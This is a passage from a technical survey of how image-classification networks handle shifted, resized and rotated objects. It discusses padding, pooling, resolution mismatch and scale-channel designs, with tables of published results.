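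For a score that is equally likely to peak anywhere, a counting argument gives a guarantee. An image n pixels wide contains m = n − k + 1 positions for a crop of width k in each direction. Across all shifts of up to Δ pixels, (m + 2Δ)² different crops appear in at least one version of the image, and (m − 2Δ)² appear in all of them. If the highest score of all belongs to a crop that every version contains, every version leads to the same choice. The probability of this is

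((m − 2Δ)/(m + 2Δ))².

Shifman and Weiss took crops 140 pixels wide from images 224 pixels wide, so m = 85. The guarantee is (83/87)², or 91.0%, for one-pixel shifts and 42.3% for shifts of up to nine pixels. It holds for any classifier and any output, since the pixels are identical.

The table shows the results with the nearly random score, in per cent. The last four columns give the share of images whose output changed under the worst one-pixel shift.

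| Network | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with crop selection | Retrieval, alone | Retrieval, with selection | Label, alone | Label, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 | 73.3 | 40.8 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 78.1 | 34.4 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 67.8 | 43.0 | 4.9 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 82.7 | 37.6 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

The results are better than the guarantee because two different crops often lead to the same answer. Shifman and Weiss call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is fair for DINOv2 but not for the two ConvNeXts, whose accuracy fell by about five points. A crop 140 pixels wide contains only 39% of the image, and removing the rest evidently affects DINOv2 less. Larger crops would reduce accuracy less but weaken the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss note that a program could instead select crops of the full 224 pixels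 from the original photograph, and they expect that this would avoid any loss of accuracy.

For cyclic shifts, the program can also evaluate crops that wrap around the edges. Every shifted version then contains the same crops, so the program always chooses the same one and consistency is 100%. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9% in this test with the Mexican hat score. APS applies the same principle within each layer, selecting which samples to keep based on the content.

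Crop selection handles only whole-pixel shifts. A half-pixel shift changes every pixel's value. This can completely change the remainder after division that the program uses to choose a crop, so it may pick one from another part of the picture. Shifman and Weiss suggested enlarging the image before choosing a crop but had not tested this.

### Extending the repairs to transformers

*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) brought AFC's approach to transformers, which have an extra obstacle. Standard attention, the operation with which a transformer relates the patches of an image to one another, is not equivariant to shifts smaller than a patch. Michaeli and Soudry therefore started from XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature maps instead of patches. To compare two maps a and b, it multiplies their values position by position and adds up the products,

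Σₓ a(x) b(x).

If two feature maps shift together, the sum of their products over all positions doesn't change, because it contains the same products in a different order. XCiT uses such sums as weights for mixing the feature maps at each position, so the mixed maps shift along with the image. This also holds for fractional shifts when the maps contain no aliasing.

The rest of the redesign follows AFC, with blurs before the strides, the new normalisation and a finer grid around the nonlinear steps. But polynomial activations lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%, so Michaeli and Soudry kept the usual smooth relative of the ReLU and accepted a little aliasing. The table gives their ImageNet results for this model, in per cent. All the shifts are cyclic, and the worst case covers whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels in each direction.

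| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shift | Consistency, half-pixel shift | Worst case, whole pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 |
| XCiT-Nano with APS | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 68.4 |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 |

The alias-free version recovered 19 points of worst-case accuracy without losing ordinary accuracy. It lacks AFC's exact guarantee, but a random shift changed only about 1% of its predicted labels.

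Michaeli and Soudry also tested the larger XCiT-Small under two kinds of realistic shift. They moved the crop by up to six whole pixels and the image by sixths of a pixel with ordinary interpolation. In both tests, the alias-free version had higher worst-case accuracy than standard XCiT, XCiT with APS and three other transformers, including a ViT with more than three times as many weights. That ViT lost the most accuracy when the crop moved by whole pixels but did better than standard XCiT under the fractional shifts, so a network's ranking on one kind of shift may not hold for another.

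The price is still training time, which rose from 69 hours to 487 for XCiT-Small.

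## Objects placed where training never showed them

The redesigned networks in the previous section trained on photographs with objects in many positions, and most of the tests shifted the image by only a few pixels. A harder test is to train a network on objects in one part of the frame and then show it the same objects elsewhere.

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, ran this test on seven convolutional networks. For training, they shrank each object to 50 × 50 pixels and placed it halfway up the left edge of a black canvas 224 pixels wide. They used five datasets of ten classes each, covering handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters, clothing, rendered 3D models of everyday objects, and unfamiliar 3D shapes with only one picture per shape. Every network reached at least 95% accuracy at the training position. Biscione and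 Bowers then tested the networks on the same pictures placed all over the canvas, so any loss of accuracy came from the change of position.

AlexNet and VGG16, trained from scratch in this way, did no better than guessing on any of the datasets. Most of the networks were accurate at the trained position but quickly lost accuracy when the object was moved a short distance. The exception was DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. It did well on most of the datasets.

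Aliasing can't be the main cause, because a version of VGG16 with Zhang's blur did only slightly better than the ordinary one.

### A separate weight for every position

VGG16 and AlexNet end with fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in the last feature map. Suppose that this map has only two positions, left and right, and that a filter for cup handles gives the responses a_L and a_R there. The score for "cup" is then

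w_L a_L + w_R a_R.

Training changes a weight in proportion to its input. If every cup in training is on the left, the filter's response on the right, a_R, is always zero, so its weight w_R never changes. Training might raise the left weight w_L to 2 while w_R stays at its random starting value of −0.1. A cup on the right then gets a score of −0.1 times the filter's response, even though the filter has detected the handle. Global average pooling avoids this by applying one weight to the average of a_L and a_R.

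Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020), in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, tested this remedy on VGG16 with 24 unfamiliar 3D shapes, each 40 pixels wide. The standard network, trained from scratch at one position, didn't generalise much beyond it. With global average pooling, the network identified the shapes correctly at every displacement they tested, up to 160 pixels.

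ResNet-50 includes global pooling as standard but still failed Biscione and Bowers's test. Its accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard, a pattern usually attributed to stride. Biscione and Bowers could not explain why VGG16 with global pooling did not have the same problem.

### How the border gives position away

The zeros that most networks add around the edge of an image (zero padding) keep the maps from shrinking at every layer, but they also let a network work out where an object is. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, explain how. Take a filter with the weights 1, 0, 0, which copies every value one place to the right:

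- 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0
- 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

The largest value is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the result of global pooling still depends on which end the object was at. The proof in the first section assumed that a shifted object produces the same responses in different places. That assumption fails here because the object's response falls outside the map, even though the object is still in the frame. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with one layer, a single 5 × 5 filter and global max-pooling to tell whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image, and it was right every time.

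The effect spreads inwards through successive layers. Researchers tested how far by placing small photographs in one of two corners of a black square, then surrounding the square with a black border of increasing width. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two corners when the border was 128 pixels wide. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so a network of this kind can detect an object's position anywhere in the image.

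It will also use that information if doing so helps in training. Kayhan and van Gemert made images with a red block and a green block, in which the class depended only on which block was on the left. In training, pairs with red on the left were always near the top of the image, and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom. The table gives accuracy on test images with the same arrangement and on images with the top and bottom placements swapped.

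| Treatment of the border | Same arrangement | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 8.4% means the network had mostly learned to tell top from bottom rather than red-first from green-first. On an i.i.d. test set, which would have the same arrangement as the training images, the network would score 99.8%.

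Full convolution adds a wider border of zeros, so that every weight in the filter passes over every pixel and no response is lost. Circular padding also treats all positions alike, but it brings in false content from the opposite edge. On a subset of ImageNet with diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels, full convolution raised the consistency of ResNet-34 from 87.6% to 90.1%. It barely helped VGG16 in Biscione and Bowers's test, probably because the network still had its fully connected layers.

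Networks trained on ordinary photographs contain position information too. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze networks trained on ImageNet and added one small layer, which they trained to output a picture that brightens steadily from left to right whatever the input image. The layer's output had a rank correlation with the correct picture of 0.74 when it received feature maps from VGG16, 0.93 when it received those from ResNet-152, and 0.01 when it received raw pixels.

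Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation to 0.38. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network had been trained with padding. But adding two rings of zeros to the small layer raised its correlation on raw pixels from 0.01 to 0.40, which is more direct evidence that the padding supplies the information.

Position information can also pass through global average pooling. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed CIFAR-10 pictures in the cells of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell from the pooled averages alone. Even with 49 cells, it was right 100% of the time, but accuracy fell to 21% when they randomly shuffled the order of the averages. Particular feature maps had evidently come to encode particular places, so the averages indicated where the picture was. This network was trained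 to identify position, but the group also recovered position from networks trained for other tasks.

Padding can cause failures in practical systems. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one frame from a moving car and missed it in the next. Zero padding had produced lines in the feature maps that matched nothing in the scene. One line created a band near the top of the image where the detector favoured "background", and a light in that band scored only 7%. Moving the image up or down made the light detectable again, as did filling the border with mirrored pixels instead of zeros.

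### An invariance that carries over to new objects

The networks that failed Biscione and Bowers's test were trained only on objects at the left edge. Networks of the same designs were always more accurate elsewhere on the canvas when they were trained first on ImageNet (pretraining) and then on the objects at the left edge (fine-tuning). On 26 classes of handwritten letters, VGG16's accuracy across the canvas was 5% without pretraining, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, and 84% with it.

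Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random crops in ImageNet training had taught the networks to ignore position. Bouchacourt and colleagues' measurements suggest that the photographs themselves contributed more than the crops. Either explanation implies that any dataset with objects at varied positions should teach networks to ignore position. Biscione and Bowers therefore pretrained four networks on one of their five datasets, with the objects scattered over the whole canvas. They then fine-tuned each network on another dataset with the objects at the left edge, and tested it on that dataset with objects all over the canvas.

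Most combinations scored far above chance. For example, a VGG16 trained on scattered letters and then on digits only at the left edge recognised 96.8% of the digits across the canvas, so it must have learned something about position that was not specific to letters.

Pretraining on simple objects worked badly when the new objects were more complicated. Fine-tuning could also undo some of what a network had learned. After networks had learned 3D models scattered across the canvas to at least 95% accuracy, further training on the same models at the left edge lowered average accuracy across the canvas to about 80%. This is catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites weights that an earlier skill depended on.

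If so, accuracy after fine-tuning underestimates how much invariance the pretraining produced. To measure it directly, Biscione and Bowers compared the activations in the network's second-to-last layer for an object at the left edge and the same object elsewhere. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional to each other. High similarity alone proves little, because some untrained networks respond almost identically to every image. The measure corrects for this:

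I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

T is the average similarity between two positions of the same object, and U is the average similarity between different objects at those two positions. A network with T = 0.90 and U = 0.20 gets 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. A network that responds alike to everything might have T = 0.98 and U = 0.98, and it gets zero. (It is the equivalent of Model R in the first section, which labelled every picture "dog".)

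Untrained networks nearly always scored below 0.2. After training on one scattered dataset, networks averaged 0.83 on the datasets they had not yet seen. The score fell after fine-tuning at the left edge, as the interference explanation predicts.

The pretraining has to show each kind of object in many places. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed two letters in each, so the training images covered the whole canvas but each letter stayed within one area. The network recognised the letters only in their own areas, and it did not generalise to digits either. In another experiment, 25 letters appeared all over the canvas and one appeared only in the upper right quadrant. The network never recognised that letter anywhere else.

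The last result seems to conflict with the success of fine-tuning, where the new objects also appeared in only one place. A likely difference is that position helped identify the letters when some of them had their own area, as it did with the red and green blocks. In fine-tuning, all the classes were at the left edge, so position didn't help tell them apart.

### Architecture and training data compared

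An earlier experiment had pointed to training data as the main source of invariance. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, centred MNIST digits in a 40 × 40 frame and moved them by up to ten pixels horizontally and vertically. For every shift, he measured the distance between the network's scores for the shifted digit and for the centred one, and divided it by the typical distance between the scores of different classes. A value of 0 means that the shift did not change the scores, and a value of 1 means that it changed them as much as a change of class typically would. Plotting the values for all shifts gives a translation-sensitivity map.

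Kauderer-Abrams compared five small networks with one or two convolutional layers and up to two pooling layers. He trained each network once on 50,000 centred digits and once on four shifted copies of each of 12,500 digits, so that both training sets were the same size. All the networks scored between 98% and 99% on test digits, but every network trained on shifted digits was much less sensitive to shifts than any network trained on centred ones. This held even when the network trained on shifted digits had one convolutional layer and no pooling, and the other had two convolutional and two pooling layers. Extra layers helped only when the training digits were shifted.

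He concluded that architecture plays a secondary role. That holds for the five designs he compared, but all of them had a fully connected layer and none had global pooling, which made a large difference to VGG16.

*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* used photographs to measure the effect of global pooling. The researchers kept the convolutional layers of a pretrained VGG16 and trained new final layers on 160 ImageNet classes. The baseline's final layer had one weight for each combination of 64 positions, 512 feature maps and 160 classes, or about 5.2 million weights. Averaging over the positions reduced this to 82,080 parameters (512 × 160 weights, plus one bias per class). The researchers then shifted the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction and filled the gaps by repeating the picture, which avoided black edges.

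The table gives the average accuracy over all shifts and how far this fell below the accuracy on centred images. The last column is the sum of the two.

| Final layers | Average over shifts | Drop from centre | Centred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per position (baseline) | 64% | 9 points | 73% |
| Global average of the last maps ("Final") | 66.4% | 6 points | 72% |
| Global averages from several depths ("Multi") | 63.6% | 5 points | 69% |
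| Several averages plus one weight per position ("Flat") | 67% | 9 points | 76% |

The paper's summary combines the 66.4% accuracy of "Final" with the smaller drop of "Multi", but no single version achieved both. "Multi" had the smallest drop mainly because it was less accurate on centred images, and on shifted images it was no better than the baseline. "Final" gained about two points over the baseline on shifted images, with far fewer weights to train. This gain is small compared with the rise from near chance to perfect accuracy in Blything and colleagues' test, presumably because the pretrained layers and varied photographs had already made the baseline fairly tolerant of shifts.

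Global pooling brought no such gain for scaling or rotation. With rotations of up to 20 degrees, the baseline and "Flat" performed best, staying above 62%, and "Multi" performed worst. The baseline and "Flat" also did slightly better on shrunken images.

### How people do on the same kind of test

Blything and colleagues ran a similar test on 70 people, with the same 24 unfamiliar shapes they had used for VGG16. Participants learned to sort the shapes into two categories while looking at a fixed point. An eye tracker hid the shape if their gaze moved away, so the experimenters controlled where on the retina the image fell. Each shape was 5 degrees of visual angle wide. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

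One group of ten learned the shapes at the centre of gaze. When each shape appeared for a tenth of a second, they sorted 97% correctly there and 82% correctly at 9 degrees to the side. Another group learned the shapes 9 degrees to one side and sorted 84% correctly at 9 degrees to the other side, a move of 18 degrees, or 3.6 times the width of the shape.

Other researchers have found much narrower limits. In *Scale and translation-invariance for novel objects in human vision*, Han, Roig and colleagues (2020) briefly showed two Korean letters to people who didn't know the script and asked whether the letters were the same. Accuracy stayed high for letters 2 degrees high when the second letter appeared 7 degrees from the centre, but for letters half a degree high it dropped significantly at only 1 degree.

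Blything, Biscione and Bowers (2020) challenge Han and colleagues' study in *A case for robust translation tolerance in humans and CNNs*. They point out that people see less sharply away from the centre of gaze, so a letter there may be hard to recognise even if it has not moved. Using Han and colleagues' data, Blything and colleagues compared letters that reappeared in the same place with letters that reappeared equally far from the centre of gaze on the opposite side. Accuracy was similar, even when the move was 14 degrees. They conclude that tolerance of translation is nearly complete and that sharpness of vision sets the limit.

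That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The experiments with unfamiliar shapes included three comparisons between trained and untrained places equally far from the centre. Accuracy fell from 93% at the trained place to 85% at the untrained one in the first comparison, from 97% to 89% in the second, and from 83% to 81% in the third. So changing position seems to lower accuracy slightly by itself, but far less than it does for a VGG16 trained from scratch.

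People in such an experiment have spent their lives seeing objects in all parts of their visual field, so a pretrained network is a fairer comparison. VGG16 with ImageNet pretraining and its usual fully connected layers fell from about 100% to about 85% when the shapes moved by up to four times their width, close to the human results. The causes probably differ, because the network's canvas was equally sharp everywhere, unlike a person's visual field. Blything and colleagues suggest that the network's weak spots may reflect chance features of the ImageNet photographs, such as photographer's bias.

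## Objects shown at other sizes

When an object moves across the frame, its pixels keep their arrangement, so a filter responds to it just as strongly in the new place. Enlarging the object changes the arrangement itself. Take a filter with the weights −1, 1, 1, −1, which responds most strongly to a bright bar two pixels wide. Here are its responses to such a bar and to the same bar at double the size:

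- 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives −1, 0, 2, 0, −1
- 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0

The large bar doesn't produce the response of 2 that the small bar did, so no shift turns the first set of responses into the second. Global pooling can't correct for this, because it ignores only the positions of the values, and here the values themselves differ. A ReLU with a threshold of 1.5 would give a positive output for the small bar and zero for the large one.

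A filter twice as wide with weights half as large (−½, −½, ½, ½, ½, ½, −½, −½) would again respond to the large bar with a 2. But a standard network has such a filter only if training produces one. Jansson and Lindeberg (2021) point out in *Scale-invariant scale-channel networks* that the fixed filter width, depth and pooling of a convolutional network together give it a preferred object size. The network can learn to tolerate other sizes only from its training data.

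### Three tests of size

Experiments on object size differ in what they change. Suppose a photograph 224 pixels wide shows a dog 112 pixels wide. The table lists three ways to halve some property of this image.

| Test image | Width of the dog | Share of the frame's width | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 112 pixels | one half | full |
| Smaller dog in the same frame | 56 pixels | one quarter | reduced |
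| Whole picture fed in at 112 pixels | 56 pixels | one half | reduced |
| Whole picture shrunk to 112 pixels, then enlarged to 224 | 112 pixels | one half | reduced |

*Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?* (2020) defines an object's scale as the proportion of the field of view that it occupies. By that definition, a dog changes scale when it is made smaller within the same frame. Feeding the network a smaller copy of the whole picture changes the resolution, not the dog's scale, and shrinking the picture and then enlarging it to its original size only removes detail.

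To test the effect of object size, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto uncluttered backgrounds. Their dataset, SI-Score, shows 614 objects from 62 classes, upright and centred, at sizes from 1% to 100% of the image area. Networks were less sensitive to object size when they were larger and trained on more images.

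*SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) also compared two versions of ResNet-50 on the same images. One used batch normalisation, which adjusts the values in a feature map using averages over many training images, and the other used group normalisation, which takes the averages from a single image. The version with group normalisation was more accurate on small objects, while the version with batch normalisation was more accurate on objects that filled at least 40% of the image. Which version is more accurate overall therefore depends on how many objects of each size the test set contains.

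An object that covers 1% of a 224-pixel image is only about 22 pixels wide, so lost detail also reduces accuracy at the smallest sizes.

### The size mismatch in ordinary testing

The standard procedure for measuring held-out accuracy already changes the size of objects. In training, random crops usually cover 8% to 100% of the photograph's area and are resized to 224 × 224 pixels. In testing, the program typically shrinks the whole photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then takes the central 224 × 224 pixels.

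Suppose a square photograph 448 pixels wide shows a horse 200 pixels wide. A training crop with a quarter of the area is 224 pixels wide and needs no resizing, so the horse stays 200 pixels wide. In testing, the program shrinks the photograph to 256 pixels wide, which shrinks the horse to 114.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out the general relation. If the crop covers a share σ² of the photograph's area, then

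size in testing / size in training = σ × 256/224.

For the horse, σ = 0.5 and the ratio is 0.57. The ratio averages about 0.80 over all the crops, so objects look roughly a fifth smaller in testing than in training. The images that reach the network therefore have different distributions in training and testing, even if the original photographs come from the same one.

Enlarging the test images corrects the object sizes. To cancel a ratio of 0.80, the images have to be 1.25 times as wide, or 280 pixels instead of 224. Touvron and colleagues tried several test sizes on a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels, and 288 pixels worked best, raising accuracy from 77.0% to 78.4%. They also trained a network on crops of a fixed size, which avoids most of the mismatch. For that network, the best larger test size they reported raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

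The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, in per cent, for different combinations of training and testing resolution.

| Testing resolution | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 480 | 9.7 | 63.9 | 75.9 | 78.7 |

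When test images shrink from 224 to 64 pixels, unfamiliar size lowers accuracy more than lost detail does. The network trained at 224 pixels falls 47.6 points, from 77.0% to 29.4%, but a network trained at 64 pixels gets 63.2% on images of that size. Lost detail can therefore explain at most 13.8 points of the fall, and at least 33.8 come from the mismatch with training. The network trained at 64 pixels also drops to 9.7% on images 480 pixels wide, even though they contain far more detail than any it trained on.

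Part of the mismatch comes from global pooling. For a 64-pixel image, ResNet-50's final feature maps have four positions instead of the usual 49. An average of four values varies more than an average of 49 and is more often exactly zero. The share of zeros among the pooled averages rose from 0.5% to 29.8%, so the final layer received values unlike those it had been trained on.

Touvron and colleagues adjusted for this by briefly retraining the last layers at the new resolution. This raised the 224-pixel network's accuracy to 79.0% on images 384 pixels wide. On images 64 pixels wide, it reached 41.7%, still far below the 63.2% of the network trained at that size. The earlier filters, which were not retrained, presumably account for most of the remaining gap.

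The mismatch also affects networks that share their weights across several resolutions. In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020), sharing weights raised accuracy at high resolutions and lowered it at the lowest resolution. Both effects weakened when the researchers reduced the mismatch.

Choosing the best size for each image could in principle help much more. According to *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), classifiers as old as AlexNet could reach nearly 90% accuracy with the best zoom for each image. This figure is an upper limit, because finding the best zoom requires knowing the correct label. It is the opposite of worst-case accuracy, since an image counts as correct if the classifier gets it right at any one of many zooms, and some of those successes will be lucky.

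### Running one network on several sizes

A scale-channel network avoids having to choose a size in advance. It makes several copies of the image at different sizes, runs the same network with the same weights on each, and combines the scores by taking the largest or the average for every class. Write φ(x) for the network's score for one class and Sₛx for the image x enlarged by a factor s. With the largest score, the output is

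F(x) = maxₛ φ(Sₛx).

Enlarging the original image by a factor t replaces every Sₛx with Sₛₜx. If the channels cover every possible factor, the products st take the same values as s, so the largest score is unchanged.

A real network has a limited number of channels. Suppose it uses copies of the image at ½, 1, 2 and 4 times the original size, and their scores for "cup" are 1, 6, 2 and 0. If the cup doubles in size, the first three channels give 6, 2 and 0, and the fourth receives the cup at 8 times its original size, which no channel received before. The output is the highest score, so it remains 6 as long as the fourth channel's score is no higher. The argument also assumes that resizing is exact, but resizing a grid of pixels loses detail or adds false detail.

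Jansson and Lindeberg tested the idea on MNIST digits centred in 112-pixel images. They trained each network on digits of a single size (1, 2 or 4 times the original) and tested it on many sizes. Their scale-channel networks had 17 channels, with scaling factors from ½ to 8. Each channel processed a fixed-size window at the centre of its rescaled copy of the image, so channels with larger factors covered a smaller part of the image in finer detail.

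They also built two variants. In one, the network slid over each entire copy and kept the highest score. In the other, a final layer with a separate weight for each channel replaced the maximum or average. The single-size version of this second variant had three channels because it did worse with more. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first column of results is an average over the three training sizes.

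| Network | One training size, tested on 1 to 4 | Trained on 1 to 4, tested on 1 to 4 | Trained on 1 to 4, tested on ½ to 1 | Trained on 1 to 4, tested on 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 61.7 | 99.1 | 88.2 | 74.0 |
| Channels, average | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 96.5 |
| Channels, maximum | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 94.4 |
| Channels, sliding window | 97.6 | 98.8 | 97.1 | 79.4 |
| Channels, separate weights | 59.0 | 99.3 | 89.7 | 89.5 |

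Networks that took the average or maximum needed training at only one size. The variant with separate weights did no better than the standard network, because training at one size left its weights for other sizes almost arbitrary. VGG16 failed on objects in new positions for a similar reason. Sliding the network over an enlarged copy creates a different problem, because the network then processes close-up fragments of a digit that can resemble another digit.

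Training on many sizes made the standard network accurate within that range but not beyond it. Some of its errors on the largest digits come from cropping, because parts of a digit can fall outside the frame above size 4. But the network that averaged its channels was tested on the same cropped digits and still scored 96.5%.

CIFAR-10 pictures are small and tightly cropped, so shrinking them removes detail and enlarging them pushes parts of the object out of the frame. Jansson and Lindeberg trained networks on the original pictures and tested them on resized ones. At half size, accuracy rose from about 40% with a standard network to above 70% with scale channels, and at double size it rose from about 30% to about 50%. The scale channels could not restore the information lost in resizing.

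It is also possible to resize the filters instead of the image, as with the wider bar filter. For this the network needs filters with a known shape at every size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, built them from a bell curve g of width σ and its derivatives. In one dimension, a simple filter of this kind is

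w(x; σ) = C₁ σ g′(x; σ) + C₂ σ² g″(x; σ).

Training sets C₁ and C₂, and the network uses the same values at every width σ. The powers of σ keep the response equally strong when the pattern and the filter grow together. These networks generalised well to CIFAR-10 pictures and small images of clothing resized over a factor of four. Adding third derivatives helped with large objects, but stopping at second derivatives worked better for small ones.

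The early versions were fairly shallow. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) added ResNet-style shortcuts, proved that the deeper networks remain invariant to size, and obtained substantially higher accuracy. They again trained at one size and tested at sizes spanning a factor of four, this time including STL-10, a harder collection of photographs. A smooth version of the maximum was the most reliable of three ways to combine results from different sizes. The proof applies to continuous images, so the invariance is approximate for images made of pixels.

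### Accuracy and tolerance of shrinking

Most ImageNet networks have no such channels, and they differ in how far their images can shrink before accuracy suffers. Kirupakaran (2026) examined why in *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*. The study covered 20 networks from seven families: five ResNets, five EfficientNets, three DenseNets, three ConvNeXts, two MobileNets, a ViT and a Swin.

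Let A(s) be a network's accuracy when the images shrink to a fraction s of their normal width, and let A be its accuracy at full size. The characteristic scale is the smallest fraction at which the network keeps a share τ of its normal accuracy:

S = min{s : A(s)/A ≥ τ}.

For example, if τ = 0.9, a network with 80% accuracy has to stay at 72% or above. If it scores 68% at half size and 73% at 0.6 of full size, with no measurements in between, its characteristic scale is 0.6. A lower characteristic scale means the network tolerates more shrinking.

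More accurate networks had lower characteristic scales. The correlation was r = −0.890, and differences in accuracy accounted for 79% of the variance. The fitted line was

S = 1.639 − 1.282A,

with A as a fraction. For a network with 70% accuracy it predicts

1.639 − 1.282 × 0.70 = 0.74,

and for one with 80% accuracy it predicts 0.61. If full size is 224 pixels, these thresholds are about 166 and 137 pixels. The line can't hold for much weaker networks, since below about 50% accuracy it predicts a characteristic scale above 1, which the definition rules out.

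This is evidence that held-out accuracy can predict robustness. The definition divides by each network's own accuracy, so the result isn't simply due to accurate networks starting from a higher level. It also doesn't depend on any one network or family. Leaving out one network at a time gave correlations between −0.914 and −0.857, and leaving out a whole family gave correlations between −0.915 and −0.845. Once Kirupakaran had taken accuracy into account, the number of weights in a network added almost nothing to the prediction.

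The study also found almost no correlation between characteristic scale and the stability of a network's internal representation under shrinking (r = −0.003). But with 20 networks, the 95% interval runs from −0.528 to 0.480, so a moderate correlation in either direction remains possible.

Two missing details make the thresholds hard to interpret. Kirupakaran gives no value for τ, so 0.61 could be the point where a network loses a tenth of its accuracy or half of it. The paper also doesn't specify whether the program enlarged the shrunken images again before classifying them. It probably did, because a standard ViT accepts only one image size. In that case, the objects kept their share of the frame and the test measured tolerance of lost detail. If the program didn't enlarge the images, the thresholds also reflect the kind of mismatch that Touvron and colleagues measured.

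Kirupakaran subtracts the predicted characteristic scale from the observed one, so a positive difference means that the network needed larger images than predicted from its accuracy. Such a network is less tolerant than expected, but the paper describes it as more tolerant. On the published figures, Swin (+0.057) was less tolerant than expected and MobileNetV2 (−0.055) was more tolerant.

Accuracy was a much poorer guide in a test with computer-rendered objects. *PUG* (2023) used a video game engine to render objects from 151 ImageNet classes at seven sizes. The table shows five of the 11 networks tested, with accuracy in per cent.

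| Network | ImageNet photographs | Rendered objects, average over sizes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 |
| ViT, base size, extra training data | 84.3 | 33.0 |
| ViT, large | 85.8 | 46.4 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 72.8 | 50.6 |

Over all 11 networks, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.03. Leaving out the four that trained on images with text raises it to about 0.4, which could easily be chance with seven networks. The rendered objects also look different from photographs, so the low scores are not due to size alone. Kirupakaran's networks were tested on degraded copies of the same photographs used to measure their accuracy, so it is less surprising that accuracy carried over there.

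A correlation between test accuracy and invariance across ordinary networks doesn't mean that any of them is invariant, or that accuracy will identify a network that is. Jansson and Lindeberg's networks all had similar accuracy on digits of the size they were trained on, but their average accuracy over sizes from 1 to 4 ranged from 59.0% to 99.3%.

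## Familiar objects in unusual poses

Resizing a photograph of a bus changes how large the bus looks but not which side is visible. Turning the bus in depth exposes other surfaces, such as the roof or the underside, which random crops and in-plane rotations of the photograph can't show. Researchers therefore test pose with rendered 3D models or with photographs of a real object from different angles.

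### A search over six pose parameters

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 textured 3D models and kept the 30 that looked best when rendered, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus, and ten were other street objects, such as a traffic light.

Six numbers set the pose of each object. Three are angles: yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, like a car changing direction, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. The other three move it sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. The program applies the three rotations to every corner v of the 3D model and then adds a shift T:

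v′ = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + T.

The background was a plain grey-brown, the average colour of ImageNet photographs, so the network couldn't guess the object from its surroundings.

Alcorn and colleagues first checked whether Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet, could recognise the rendered objects. They rendered each object upright, at 12 yaw angles and three distances, and the network labelled 83.2% of these pictures correctly. The artificial look of the pictures therefore did not hinder recognition much.

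They then drew poses at random, allowing any combination of angles and any position that kept the object's centre in the frame. Median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%, which is the source of the paper's best-known claim, that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. Brighter or darker lighting made little difference. The wrong answers varied so much that the 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels.

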